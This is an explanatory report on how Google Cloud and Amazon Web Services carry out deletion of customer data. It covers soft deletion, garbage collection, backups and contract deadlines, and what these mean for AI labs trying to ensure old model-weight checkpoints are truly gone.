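# How cloud providers delete customer data, and what they promise about AI model weights

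## What deleting model weights on a rented cloud involves

Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train and run their models largely on computers that belong to other companies. The cloud provider, which owns or operates these computers, also controls the drives that store the models, so a lab cannot wipe them itself. To delete a model, the lab sends a request through the provider's software, and the provider's systems complete the deletion over days or months. Google Cloud, for example, publishes a limit of about 180 days for the whole process.

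Privacy law has long dealt with cloud deletion, mainly out of concern that somebody might read a customer's records. Model weights raise a different concern, because anyone who has a copy can run the model.

### Weights, checkpoints and their size

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Reproducing a leading model from scratch takes training data, algorithms and an enormous amount of computing, but a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and enough computing to run it. RAND priced that computing at the time at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A leak is also permanent, and RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the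 most capable models of its time had leaked.

During training, a lab regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which it can resume after a hardware failure. A checkpoint usually also includes the optimizer state, the values the training algorithm keeps for each parameter to calculate the size of its next adjustment. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, treats this state as essential for restarting a run.

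The optimizer state takes up most of the space. *TierCheck* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a common arrangement, in which the lab trains at mixed precision with an optimizer called Adam. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight that the model computes with. Adam adds 12 bytes: 4 for a more precise 32-bit master copy of the same weight, and 4 for each of two running averages. A model with Φ parameters thus needs

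2Φ + 12Φ = 14Φ bytes.

For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, the weights alone take 2 terabytes and the full checkpoint takes 14. *LLMTailor* (2026) also reports that a checkpoint is at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. Other optimizers and number formats would change this ratio.

The optimizer files contain the master copy of the weights, so a lab that deletes only the 2 terabytes of 16-bit weights leaves behind a complete, higher-precision copy of the model. Training software also splits the model's state among the accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips that do the computing) and writes each checkpoint as many separate files. A lab that keeps a hundred checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model has 1.4 petabytes to delete, spread over a very large number of files, and it needs an accurate list of them.

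### Where the copies lie

A checkpoint begins in accelerator memory. Often there is already more than one copy, because training software commonly loads the same model onto several groups of accelerators and feeds each group different data.

The software may first save the weights from memory to the local drives inside the rented machines, because that is quick and lets training continue. It then copies the files to a shared file system, which every machine in the cluster can read. Labs keep files for longer in object storage, a service that holds each file as a named object and spreads several copies, or enough redundant pieces to rebuild it, over different drives. Object storage and shared file systems are part of what providers call active storage, the live systems that serve reads and writes. Depending on the service, the provider may also keep backup storage, which holds periodic snapshots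 of those systems for a fixed time in case of disaster. The lab generally cannot see or delete the provider's own backups.

The number of copies grows once a model is in use. RAND distinguished five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access through an online interface, and installation on another organization's premises. Each setting may need its own copies. A team that retires a model and clears the training cluster may not know about a copy that a research group fine-tuned six months earlier.

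### Three meanings of "deleted"

Deletion can mean that the customer can no longer reach the data. The checkpoint disappears from the lab's console and attempts to read it fail, but the provider may still hold a complete copy. Many services have a period of soft deletion, during which the provider marks data as deleted but can still restore it. Customers want this so that they can recover data deleted by mistake or by an attacker.

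Deletion can also mean that the service can no longer retrieve the data, which engineers call logical deletion. The storage system discards the records that link the object's name to blocks on particular drives, and it cannot reassemble the object without them. The bytes may remain on the drives until garbage collection, a background process, frees the space and new data overwrites them. Backups made before the deletion may hold the object for longer.

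In the strictest sense, data is deleted when nobody can recover it with any tool. The provider can achieve this by overwriting every copy, including backups, or by media sanitization, which means erasing or destroying the physical drives. If the stored data was encrypted, the provider can instead use cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key so that the encrypted data remains but is unreadable. This works only if no copy of the key survives and no unencrypted copy of the data exists elsewhere.

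A lab can test whether it can still access a checkpoint, but it has no comparable way to test whether the provider's engineers could retrieve it or a specialist could recover it from a drive. How much a provider's promise to "delete" customer data protects the lab depends on which of these kinds of access the promise rules out.

### Who could use a leftover copy

RAND warned that a thief can steal a model's weights from a less secure copy even if the lab's security is otherwise comprehensive. A copy that the lab wrongly believes it has deleted is one such risk, because the lab has stopped monitoring it.

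An insider at the provider is the most direct threat. Administrators can reach storage systems, and technicians handle drives. RAND, writing mainly about labs' own employees, described how outsiders can bribe or extort insiders or place a trained candidate in a job. It considered insiders one of the biggest risks to a system with only moderate security. Renting adds the provider's employees to that risk, and the lab neither hires nor vets them. During soft deletion, an insider with the right permissions might restore the checkpoint. After logical deletion, the same person would need access to backups or the raw drives, and would have to reassemble the pieces.

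An intruder may break into the provider's systems or steal the lab's own credentials. A thief with an administrator's password may be able to reverse a soft deletion, just as the lab could. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes copying easier to notice, which is probably true on a closely monitored network. Size protects less well against carelessness. RAND cited a 2023 news report that Microsoft AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, more than two full checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model.

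A government can order a cloud provider to hand over data the provider still holds, or issue a preservation order, which forbids the provider from deleting specified data. Either order can cover a copy of the weights that the lab has already asked the provider to delete, as long as the provider can still retrieve it.

The next tenant of a machine could find the previous customer's data only if the provider had failed to clear the local drives or the accelerator memory. How much of the model they could find depends on the machine's last job. A machine from a large training cluster may hold only a slice of the model. One that answered users' queries may have held all of it, because the fairly small group of accelerators that runs a model has to hold the complete weights.

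### RAND's advice on limiting copies

RAND's 2024 report is still a useful starting point on how many copies of its model weights a lab should allow. It draws on interviews with about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs (SL1) to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states (SL5).

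RAND's recommendations for controlling copies begin at SL2, where a lab should keep weights only on servers, hold the encryption keys in a key management system, and regulate and monitor copies across its network. RAND called centralizing all copies on a limited number of monitored systems "a critical component", because many other protections depend on it. SL3 adds centralized, restricted management of weight storage on dedicated devices. At SL5, the lab keeps weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection and adopts a policy under which nobody can retrieve a lost key. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

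The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at each higher level. They disagreed in particular about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND wrote all this for the labs, and its subject was theft. It counted cloud providers' data centers as part of the physical protection at SL1 and said that organizations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern providers. That is fair when the alternative is a small company's own server room, but it doesn't address what the provider does with a copy after the lab has finished with it. The overview of SL2 includes the careful disposal of printed materials, but not of drives or old checkpoints.

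In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies abroad published joint guidance on AI data security that advised organizations to erase drives securely before reusing or retiring them. On a rented cloud, the provider has to do this because the lab never handles the drives.

### Which labs rent from whom

The number of companies involved has grown quickly. In October 2023, OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

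Three years later, OpenAI rents from at least half a dozen companies. The fullest count comes from a small newsletter, AIStockWire. Its *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) attributes $730.4 billion in contracts to OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, and also lists Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras as suppliers. It includes contracts at their maximum value, so it may overstate what the labs will spend. TensorWave joined these suppliers in November 2026 and will provide 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips over six years, according to Dina (2026) in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. OpenAI also leases whole sites, including a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. These figures don't show which models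 run where.

Anthropic's suppliers are better documented, because the company went public in November 2026 and had to describe them to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Its three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it has also agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Sebastian Herrera and Kahn, 2026) also lists the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda, and reports that the cloud companies own the data centers and GPUs on which Anthropic's models run.

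Anthropic told investors that its relations with its three main suppliers are "multifaceted and complex". The suppliers invest in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it. In the passages that Forlini quotes, Anthropic warned that they might "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that could inform their own strategies. The passages describe commercial risks and don't mention leftover copies of weights, but they show that the companies that carry out Anthropic's delete requests include some of its closest rivals.

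Anthropic also described software that distributes its work among different chips and clouds, which lowers costs and reduces its dependence on any one supplier. This complicates deletion, because a model that runs on three clouds needs a copy of its weights on each, and the lab must send deletion requests to three companies with different procedures and time limits.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. Anthropic could therefore have to remove its models from a very large installation at fairly short notice. In the amended filing, Anthropic added a warning that some of its providers depend on outside financing and might deliver capacity late or not at all without it. If a provider runs out of money partway through a contract, its customers' data is still on its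 drives.

The company that signs the contract may not control the building, either. AIStockWire says that data center tenants often resell the space as cloud computing, and it ranks Microsoft, itself a major provider, as the third-largest buyer of computing from others. Anthropic has begun to reduce its reliance on the big clouds by leasing computing in dedicated facilities, through a program called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that outside partners will still secure those facilities and manage them from day to day.

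## Google Cloud's four deletion stages and the 180-day limit

*Data deletion on Google Cloud* (Google Cloud, 2024) describes what Google, one of Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers, does when a customer deletes data. It divides deletion into four stages and gives a maximum of about six months, or 180 days, for the whole process.

| Stage | What happens | Google's stated timing |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion request | The customer asks for deletion and Google marks the data | Usually at once, with a goal of 24 hours |
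| Soft deletion | Google keeps the data in case the customer wants it back | Up to 30 days, depending on the service |
| Logical deletion | Google removes the data from active storage | Generally about two months after the request |
| Backup expiry | Google retires the backups that contain the data | Within six months of the request |

The two months and the six months both run from the request, so the periods overlap and should not be added together.

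Google last updated the document in May 2024 and warns that its systems may change. A 2018 white paper gave the same stages and time limits in nearly the same words (Google Cloud, 2018). Neither version includes measurements of how long deletions take. The section on retired drives is out of date. It describes overwriting them with zeros, but *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) announced that Google would start switching to destroying encryption keys in November 2025.

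### The deletion request

Cloud Storage, Google's object storage service, keeps files in containers called buckets. A lab can delete a single file, a bucket or a whole project, which is a group of machines, buckets and other resources managed together. Google treats deleting a project as a request to delete everything in it. This helps a lab that has lost track of some of its files, but it doesn't delete copies in other projects.

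When an employee deletes a Google account, Google deletes only the projects that belong to no organization and have no other owner. Google can also start a deletion itself, for instance when a customer ends its relationship with the company. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google also marks ownerless projects for deletion, unless they are linked to a billing account or an organization. A large lab's forgotten project would therefore normally remain, along with any checkpoints in it.

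Once Google has marked the data for deletion, the customer can no longer see it. *Deleting your data in Google Cloud Platform* (Chiang, 2018) describes this as confirmation of the request. The lab therefore gets its confirmation at the start of the process. Its console will look the same the next day as it does six months later, apart from files that the lab can still restore.

### Soft deletion of a whole project

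When a lab deletes a project, Google looks up the project's number and broadcasts a suspension signal to every product that holds resources under that number. Compute Engine, which rents out virtual machines, suspends the project's operations. Bigtable, a database service, puts the project's tables into a recovery period of up to 30 days. When the recovery period ends, Google broadcasts another signal for the products to begin logical deletion. It then waits for each product to acknowledge the signal, and repeats it if necessary.

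Without the acknowledgements, a product that was offline when the signal went out could keep its part of the project after every other product had deleted theirs. Google Cloud doesn't say whether a product sends its acknowledgement when it receives the signal or when it has finished deleting. It describes the acknowledgements only for deleting projects, not for deleting a single file or bucket.

The lab can track the deletion only during the recovery period. According to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*, a status command shows the project as "DELETE_REQUESTED" for 30 days, during which a project owner can restore it. After that, Google describes the project and its resources as permanently deleted, but in the deletion document, logical deletion only begins at this point. "Permanently" here means that the customer can't get the data back, though Google's systems may still hold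 it for months.

Google warns that it may delete the contents of buckets before the rest of the project, either after seven days or immediately if the lab has turned off soft deletion for the bucket. A lab that restores a project on day 20 may recover its virtual machines but not the checkpoints it stored in buckets.

### Soft deletion in Cloud Storage

Cloud Storage has its own recovery feature, called soft delete. According to Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*, Google launched it in March 2024 and turned it on for all new and existing buckets, with a seven-day recovery period. Customers can set the period from 7 to 90 days, or to zero to turn the feature off.

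Soft delete applies no matter how a file is deleted, including when new data overwrites it. If a training job saves every checkpoint under the same name, Cloud Storage keeps each replaced checkpoint for another week. Nobody can read or change a soft-deleted file, but anyone with the right permissions can list and restore it.

The customer can't end the recovery period early. This is deliberate, because an intruder who could end it early could permanently destroy the data. However, a lab that has saved weights to the wrong bucket can't permanently delete them at once either. Google Cloud's *Soft delete* says that a change of settings affects only later deletions, so a file deleted under a seven-day policy stays for seven days even if the lab then turns the feature off. The new setting can also take up to 30 seconds to take effect, so Google Cloud's *Disable soft delete* recommends waiting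 at least that long before a bulk deletion. Otherwise, Cloud Storage may soft-delete some of the files under the old policy.

Several details could mislead a lab that is trying to clear out old weights:

- If the lab deletes a whole bucket, the files inside remain for the recovery period, but nobody can list them without first restoring the bucket.
- If somebody restores a file, Cloud Storage makes a new live copy and keeps the soft-deleted one until its period ends. The lab then has to delete the new copy, which starts another recovery period.
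- If the lab uses object versioning, a separate feature that keeps old versions of files, deleting a live file only turns it into an old version. Soft deletion begins when the lab, or an automatic rule, deletes that old version as well.

Google estimates that it can restore about 10 million files an hour, so a thief with the lab's credentials probably wouldn't have to wait long, even for a checkpoint split into many thousands of files.

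Google charges for soft-deleted data at the normal storage rate. Its formula multiplies the amount deleted by the monthly price and by the recovery period as a fraction of a month. For the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a hypothetical trillion-parameter model, at the price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month that Google uses in its own example, the default period costs

14,000 × $0.02 × (7 / 30.4375) ≈ $64.

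A lab that deletes four such checkpoints a day would pay about $94,000 a year to keep each of them for an extra week. That is little compared with the cost of training, but Google suggests putting short-lived data in a separate bucket with soft delete turned off. Intermediate checkpoints fit that advice because a training run replaces them every few hours. The final weights are a harder case, because an attacker who deletes them could do damage far greater than the cost of storing them for an extra week.

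Soft deletion is also the last stage a lab can measure. Google's monitoring service reports how many bytes in each bucket are live, how many belong to old versions and how many are soft-deleted. A lab can watch the soft-deleted figure fall to zero, but that shows only that logical deletion can begin.

### Compaction and garbage collection

After the recovery period, Google removes the data from active storage. For its computing, storage and database products other than Cloud Storage, it marks the space as available and lets new data overwrite the old. In Cloud Storage it also uses cryptographic erasure, so it can complete logical deletion by destroying the encryption keys, without waiting for the data to be overwritten. According to Google's description, this protection covers a checkpoint stored in a bucket but not one stored on a virtual machine's disk.

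Google uses Bigtable to explain why overwriting takes time. Bigtable stores its tables in files that it never edits. When a customer deletes an entry, Bigtable writes a deletion record that hides the entry from anyone reading the table, but the entry stays in the older file. To remove it, Bigtable has to run a major compaction, which reads all the files that make up one section of the table and writes a single new file without the deletion records or the data they hid. Course slides from the University of Washington (2016) also identify major compaction as the step that reclaims the space.

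Compaction takes a lot of computing resources because Bigtable must copy all the data it keeps to remove a small amount of deleted data. Google therefore runs it at regular intervals instead of after every deletion.

The old files are still on the drives when compaction finishes. Bigtable removes them by mark-and-sweep garbage collection. It marks each file that a central record lists as currently used by its tables, then removes every unmarked file from storage, which frees the space for new data.

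Google has long built such delays into its storage. In the Google File System, an early system on which Bigtable stored its files, deleting a file at first only gave it a hidden name and a timestamp. A later scan removed any file that had been hidden for more than three days and cut the links to its pieces, according to lecture slides by Pallickara.

Google says two months is typically enough for two major garbage collection cycles. It doesn't explain why it allows for two, but data that a customer deletes just after a cycle starts could miss that cycle and have to wait for the next. Google says the process might finish immediately with better timing. Google is describing what generally happens, and the document sets no separate deadline for overwriting the freed space.

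The leftover bytes would be hard to use. According to Google Cloud's *Default encryption* (2024), Google splits stored data into chunks of up to several gigabytes and encrypts each with its own key. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would be split into well over a thousand chunks, spread across Google's storage systems. An attacker who stole a drive would have only a few encrypted fragments. Even an insider at Google would need access to both the chunks and the key service.

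### Backups and whether they include buckets

Google takes full and incremental snapshots of its active systems every day, week and month. It keeps each snapshot for a fixed period, and a file that a customer deletes stays in the snapshot until that period ends, unless Google destroys the file's encryption key first, which Google says "might" happen.

Google's published deletion times are hard to reconcile. Google stops copying data into new backups once it has deleted the data from active systems. If that deletion takes 60 days, a snapshot from day 59 could still contain the checkpoint, and Google would have to retire the snapshot within about 120 days to finish by day 180. Yet Google Cloud wrote in the 2018 white paper that its long-term backups preserve snapshots for up to 180 days, which could keep this one until day 239. Google may avoid the problem by leaving data marked for deletion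 out of new snapshots, keeping most snapshots for a shorter time or destroying encryption keys, but it doesn't say which.

When a backup expires, Google marks its space as available, and later backups overwrite it. The six-month limit applies to expiry, so some of the encrypted bytes could remain on a drive or tape for longer, although no working system would still point to them.

For a lab that keeps its checkpoints in buckets, it matters whether Google copies bucket contents into these backups. Google may not, because buckets already store data redundantly and further backups would be costly at petabyte scale. The deletion document doesn't address this directly. It says that backups hold copies of Google's "active systems" but doesn't list the products this covers. Its passage on Cloud Storage refers to deleted blocks in both active and backup storage, which suggests that at least some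 bucket data is backed up.

The encryption document suggests the same, but no more definitely. It names data in Cloud Storage buckets as an example of the customer content it covers, and states that Google replicates each chunk in encrypted form "for backup and disaster recovery". This could mean periodic snapshots or additional live copies that protect against the loss of a data center. A lab would have to ask Google whether its deleted weights are likely to last two months or six.

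### What the contract promises

Google's binding commitments on deletion are in Sections 6.1 to 6.3 of its standard data processing agreement, Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*. The wording of these sections matches the addendum's archived September 2024 version. A large lab may have negotiated different terms.

Section 6.1 applies during the contract. If a customer deletes data and can no longer recover it, the deletion counts as an instruction to Google to delete the data from its systems. Google must do so as soon as reasonably practicable and within 180 days, unless the law requires it to keep the data.

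The condition about recovery affects when the 180 days start. The lab can still restore a soft-deleted checkpoint, so on the most natural reading it hasn't yet given an instruction. With the default seven-day soft-delete period, the 180 days would run from day 7 to day 187. A lab could argue that they run from the original request, because the section treats the customer's use of the delete function as the instruction. The wording is ambiguous, and the table below uses the later start date.

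| What the lab deletes | Recovery period | Latest day for Google to finish |
|---|---|---|
| A file in a bucket with soft delete off | None | Day 180 |
| A file in a bucket with the default setting | 7 days | Day 187 |
| A file in a bucket with the longest setting | 90 days | Day 270 |
| A project, during the contract | Up to 30 days | Day 210 |
| All remaining data, at the end of the contract | Up to 30 days | Day 210 after the contract's term ends |

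The deletion document is more favorable to the customer, because it describes a commitment of about 180 days that includes the recovery period. It says each product's recovery period must fit within the overall timeline, and mentions periods of up to 30 days. It doesn't mention that a customer can set the recovery period in Cloud Storage to 90 days, although Google had introduced that option two months before it updated the document. A checkpoint deleted from such a bucket would stay recoverable for 90 days, so Google could not remove it from active storage in the usual two months. With the default setting, the deletion document and the addendum differ by a week, which is unlikely to matter much in practice. A lab that needs an exact date should rely on the addendum.

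Section 6.2 covers data left when the contract ends. The customer instructs Google in advance to delete all of it, including existing copies. Google may allow a recovery period of up to 30 days and then has up to 180 days to delete the data, so the total can reach 210 days. This period may also start later than the lab expects, because the addendum defines the term to include any time after termination when Google keeps the service running for a transition.

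Section 6.3 can postpone this final deletion much further. If Google is also processing the same data under another agreement still in force, the instruction in section 6.2 takes effect for that data only when the other agreement ends. For example, if Google processes a lab's checkpoints under two agreements, one ending this year and one in 2029, section 6.2 does not require Google to delete them when the first agreement ends. The 30-day and 180-day periods begin in 2029.

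This rule prevents the end of one contract from wiping out data that the customer is still using under another. It applies only to the automatic deletion at the end of a contract. A lab that wants its weights gone can delete them itself beforehand, in which case section 6.1 applies. Under either section, the addendum stays in force until Google has deleted all the customer's data, so Google must protect any leftover copy for as long as it exists.

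The addendum changes these terms for some products. Google Distributed Cloud connected, which runs on equipment outside Google's data centers, has a 180-day limit at the end of the contract and no 30-day recovery period. NetApp Volumes, a file storage service, keeps customers' data on servers that belong to another company, NetApp. For the Enterprise edition of its Cloud NGFW firewall, Google may keep files that somebody submitted for technical support and the firewall flagged as a threat, if they contain no personal data. A lab's model weights are unlikely to be among these files, but if they were, the exception for personal data probably wouldn't stop Google from keeping them.

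### How many deleted checkpoints could remain

A lab in the middle of a training run deletes checkpoints continually, so at any time it has many deletions in progress. The largest possible backlog is the number of deletions per day multiplied by the longest delay in days. For a lab that deletes four 14-terabyte checkpoints a day, with a delay of 180 days, this gives

4 × 180 = 720 checkpoints, and 720 × 14 TB = 10,080 TB,

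or about 10 petabytes that the lab can't yet be certain are gone. The calculation counts each checkpoint once and ignores the extra copies that Google keeps for reliability. If the default soft delete does move the limit to day 187, the backlog rises to 748 checkpoints.

The true figure is probably far smaller, because the calculation assumes that every deletion takes the maximum time. Google generally needs two months to delete data from active storage, so if it doesn't copy bucket contents into its backups, at most about 240 checkpoints, or 3.4 petabytes, would remain. If it destroys every copy of the relevant keys as soon as soft deletion ends, only the 28 checkpoints (392 terabytes) still in their seven-day recovery period would remain readable. With soft delete turned off as well, the readable backlog could be close to zero.

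The lab could also reduce the number of deletions by writing most checkpoints to the drives inside the rented machines and copying only one a day to a bucket. This would cut the backlog in Cloud Storage by three quarters, though the provider would still have to clear the local drives.

The size of the backlog is only a rough guide to the risk, because a thief needs just one complete checkpoint. The 28 soft-deleted checkpoints are the easiest to steal, and a checkpoint that survives only in a backup would usually be an earlier and weaker version of the model. Once the lab deletes its last checkpoint at the end of the training run, the upper limit on the backlog falls by four checkpoints a day and reaches zero after 180 days.

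## Deletion timelines at Amazon, Microsoft and the GPU rental companies

Amazon and Microsoft are Anthropic's other two main cloud suppliers, and both also rent computers to OpenAI. For the services its commitment covers, Microsoft promises to delete a customer's remaining data within 180 days of the end of a subscription. Amazon promises to delete data that remains after a customer closes an account, but its standard terms and account guide set no deadline.

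These rules apply when an account ends. The rules for deleting a single file are harder to find, but they affect a lab far more often, because a lab deletes checkpoints every day during a training run and may not close an account for years.

### Deleting a file from Amazon S3

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, keeps customers' files in an object storage service called S3, which groups them into buckets as Google's does. The effect of a delete request depends on whether the customer has turned on versioning, an optional feature that keeps old versions of each file.

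S3 permanently deletes a file at the lab's request if the bucket has never used versioning, according to AWS's *Deleting Amazon S3 objects*. The lab gets no recovery period, whereas Google allows seven days by default. As at Google, "permanently" means that the customer can't get the file back.

When a lab stores a checkpoint in an S3 bucket with versioning turned on, an ordinary delete request leaves the data in place. S3 adds a delete marker, a placeholder that becomes the newest version of the file and hides the checkpoint. If somebody deletes the marker, the checkpoint reappears. To delete the checkpoint itself, the lab has to include its version ID in the delete request.

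AWS calls this a soft delete, but unlike Google's version it has no end date. Suppose a lab keeps its 14-terabyte checkpoints in a versioned bucket, deletes four a day with ordinary requests and does nothing else. After a year it would have

4 × 365 = 1,460 checkpoints, and 1,460 × 14 TB = 20,440 TB,

or about 20 petabytes, all of it recoverable. That is twice the largest backlog that Google's 180-day limit would allow for the same lab.

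The lab can prevent this with a lifecycle rule that makes S3 delete old versions automatically. S3 can also send the lab different notifications when the rule deletes a checkpoint and when it only hides one behind a delete marker. Suspending versioning would not solve the problem, because delete requests would mostly behave as they did before the suspension.

A lab can require a one-time code from a separate device before S3 permanently deletes any version of a file, which makes it harder for an intruder to destroy the lab's models. S3 still accepts ordinary delete requests without the code, but these only add delete markers. A cleanup script that sends only ordinary requests will therefore report success for every file without permanently deleting any. Scripts can also send requests in batches of up to 1,000 files. If any request in a batch is for a specific version, the whole batch fails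 unless the script supplies a valid code.

AWS wrote its advice on deletion mainly for customers worried about losing data. It recommends turning on versioning, restricting who can delete files, and copying files to other buckets so that a copy survives a mistaken deletion. These precautions are good for the final weights of a model that a lab intends to keep, but they make an unwanted model harder to delete because they leave more copies to find and fewer employees who can delete them.

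### How S3 frees the space

S3 locates a file through a mapping from its public name to the stored data. When a customer deletes the file, S3 starts removing this mapping immediately and generally finishes within several seconds, according to AWS's *Overview of Security Processes* (2016). After that, nobody can access the file remotely, and S3 reclaims the storage space for other uses. AWS repeated this account in a later edition and gave the same one for Glacier, its archive service.

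These few seconds aren't comparable with Google's two months, which include the slower work of clearing active storage. AWS gave no figure for that work. It also wrote only about remote access and didn't say what someone with physical access to the drive could recover.

*Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes this slower work in detail. The paper, written mostly by AWS staff, covers ShardStore, then new software for the servers that hold S3's data. S3 divides customers' objects into shards and keeps copies of each shard on several servers. ShardStore stores a shard as one or more chunks and records their locations in an index. It divides each drive into tens of thousands of continuous stretches called extents and fills each extent from beginning to end, using a write pointer to mark how far it has got.

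Because ShardStore can't write in the middle of an extent, it can't overwrite a deleted chunk right away. It frees the space in steps:

1. When S3 deletes a shard, the index no longer refers to the shard's chunks, but the chunks remain on the drive.
2. Later, a background task selects an extent, scans it for chunks and looks each one up in the index.
3. The task copies the chunks that are still in use to a new extent and updates the index. It leaves the deleted chunks behind.
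4. ShardStore moves the write pointer back to the beginning of the extent. It refuses to read anything beyond the pointer, so the old chunks become unreadable through the software.
5. New data overwrites the old chunks as ShardStore fills the extent again.

Google's Bigtable frees space in much the same way. Data deleted from ShardStore is exposed during two periods. Between steps 1 and 4, the storage software can still read a deleted chunk, and the background task has to find the chunk to discard it. Between steps 4 and 5, the bytes are still on the drive, but reading them would mean bypassing ShardStore.

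If a 20-terabyte drive had 40,000 extents, each extent would hold 500 megabytes, and a single copy of a 14-terabyte checkpoint would occupy parts of at least 28,000 extents, spread over many drives. Each drive runs its own store, so the extents would become free at different times, and the last fragment might remain much longer than the average one. Recovering the complete checkpoint would become impossible much sooner, once S3 had overwritten every copy of any one chunk, although a thief might still find an incomplete model useful.

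The description of this process gives no schedule for the background task. A system like this has less to copy if it starts with the extents that contain the most deleted data. If ShardStore works that way, a deleted chunk surrounded by other customers' active files would wait the longest.

Bornholt and colleagues tested ShardStore by comparing it with a much simpler program that defined the correct behavior. After each operation, both had to hold the same keys and values. The tests kept 16 faults out of the live service. They would catch a deleted shard that the software still returned on request, but not leftover bytes on the drive, which the comparison doesn't cover. This suited the goal of making sure that S3 never loses or corrupts customers' data, but it means the tests are evidence only for logical deletion, not for erasure.

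In 2021 ShardStore held hundreds of petabytes, and AWS was gradually introducing it alongside older storage software that could serve the same requests. The paper therefore describes how part of S3 worked five years ago. The current user guide doesn't cover what happens on the drives.

### Whether Amazon sets a time limit for deleted files

The user guide explains which request removes which version of a file but gives no number of days for erasing the data. Neither edition of the security paper gave one, and a notice in the later edition stated that the paper created no contractual commitments.

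AWS's privacy pages are no more specific. Its *Data Privacy FAQs* state that customers keep full control of their content, but give no period for deletion or backups. AWS also publishes a table of its services with a column headed "Customer can delete", which is checked for S3, the rented virtual machines, the SageMaker machine learning service and FSx for Lustre, a shared file system that suits large clusters. A check mark means that a lab can start a deletion, but doesn't indicate when AWS will finish it.

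According to the same table, AWS prohibits its staff from remotely accessing customers' data and designs its systems to prevent it, except to handle customers' requests, fraud and abuse, or legal obligations. If those systems work as AWS describes, they reduce the risk from an insider while deleted chunks wait for the background task, but they don't protect against a technician who removes a drive.

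Amazon's handling of backups is clearer than Google's, though AWS doesn't settle the question either. The security papers describe S3 as storing each object on multiple devices in multiple facilities, and don't mention periodic snapshots of customers' buckets. In its standard contract, AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for backing up their own content. This suggests that AWS relies on live copies instead of keeping separate backups of S3. If so, no AWS snapshot would preserve the data for months after deletion, but any backups the lab made itself, including disk snapshots and archived copies in Glacier, would remain until the lab deleted them.

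### Closing an AWS account

A lab that leaves AWS altogether closes its account. According to the China-region edition of AWS's *Close an Amazon Web Services account*, for the next 90 days the customer can reach its files only by reopening the account. AWS then permanently closes the account and deletes its contents. The guide gives no deadline for finishing this deletion.

AWS's one exception is that it doesn't delete trails, the settings through which its CloudTrail service records activity in an account. Trails can keep delivering records after the account closes unless the customer deletes them first. These records are not copies of the model.

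A lab that stores model weights on AWS is safer deleting its checkpoints before it closes the account, although AWS tells customers that they don't need to delete anything first. Deleting the checkpoints from an unversioned bucket cuts off access within seconds, both for the lab and for anyone who has stolen its passwords. If the lab only closes the account, anyone who can reopen it within 90 days can recover the checkpoints. Reopening the account also restores the permissions that the lab had given to other accounts. AWS advises customers who protect the account with a separate login device to keep the device active until the 90 days are over.

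Large organizations usually manage many AWS accounts as a group. In any 30 days, AWS lets a customer close up to 250 of these member accounts or 20 percent of them, whichever is higher, with a maximum of 1,000. A hypothetical lab with 600 accounts could close 250 at once, another 250 after 30 days and the last 100 after 60 days. AWS would not begin deleting the contents of the last 100 until their post-closure period ended on day 150.

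### What Amazon's contract adds

Closing an account also gives notice that the customer is ending the AWS Customer Agreement, the company's standard contract. AWS promises not to remove the customer's content because of the termination during the 30 days after that, under Section 5.3(b) of the agreement, which it last updated on June 1, 2026. The customer can retrieve the content only if it has paid everything it owes.

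The 30 days in section 5.3(b) are a minimum period for keeping data, so they protect a customer who needs time to move its files but don't help one who wants AWS to delete them quickly. The account guide gives 90 days, so a customer who wants to reopen its account between day 31 and day 90 is relying on the guide rather than section 5.3(b).

The 30-day promise doesn't apply if AWS ends the customer's use of its services under section 5.2(b). That section lets AWS do so when

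- the customer has materially breached the agreement and hasn't put it right within 30 days of being notified
- AWS had grounds to suspend the customer, for example over a security risk, unpaid bills or bankruptcy, and the problem can't be fixed or is still there 30 days after the suspension
- AWS loses or has to change the way it provides technology from an outside partner
- AWS needs to comply with the law or with a government's request.

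In these cases AWS may remove the content immediately, but section 5.3(b) doesn't require it to. If the customer ends the agreement over a breach by AWS, the 30-day period still applies because the exclusion covers only terminations by AWS.

AWS can immediately suspend a customer's right to use some or all of its services, which could include the tools the customer needs to delete files. The agreement doesn't give a suspended customer another way to request deletion, so a lab in a payment dispute could have its weights remain on Amazon's drives for a month or more with no way to delete them.

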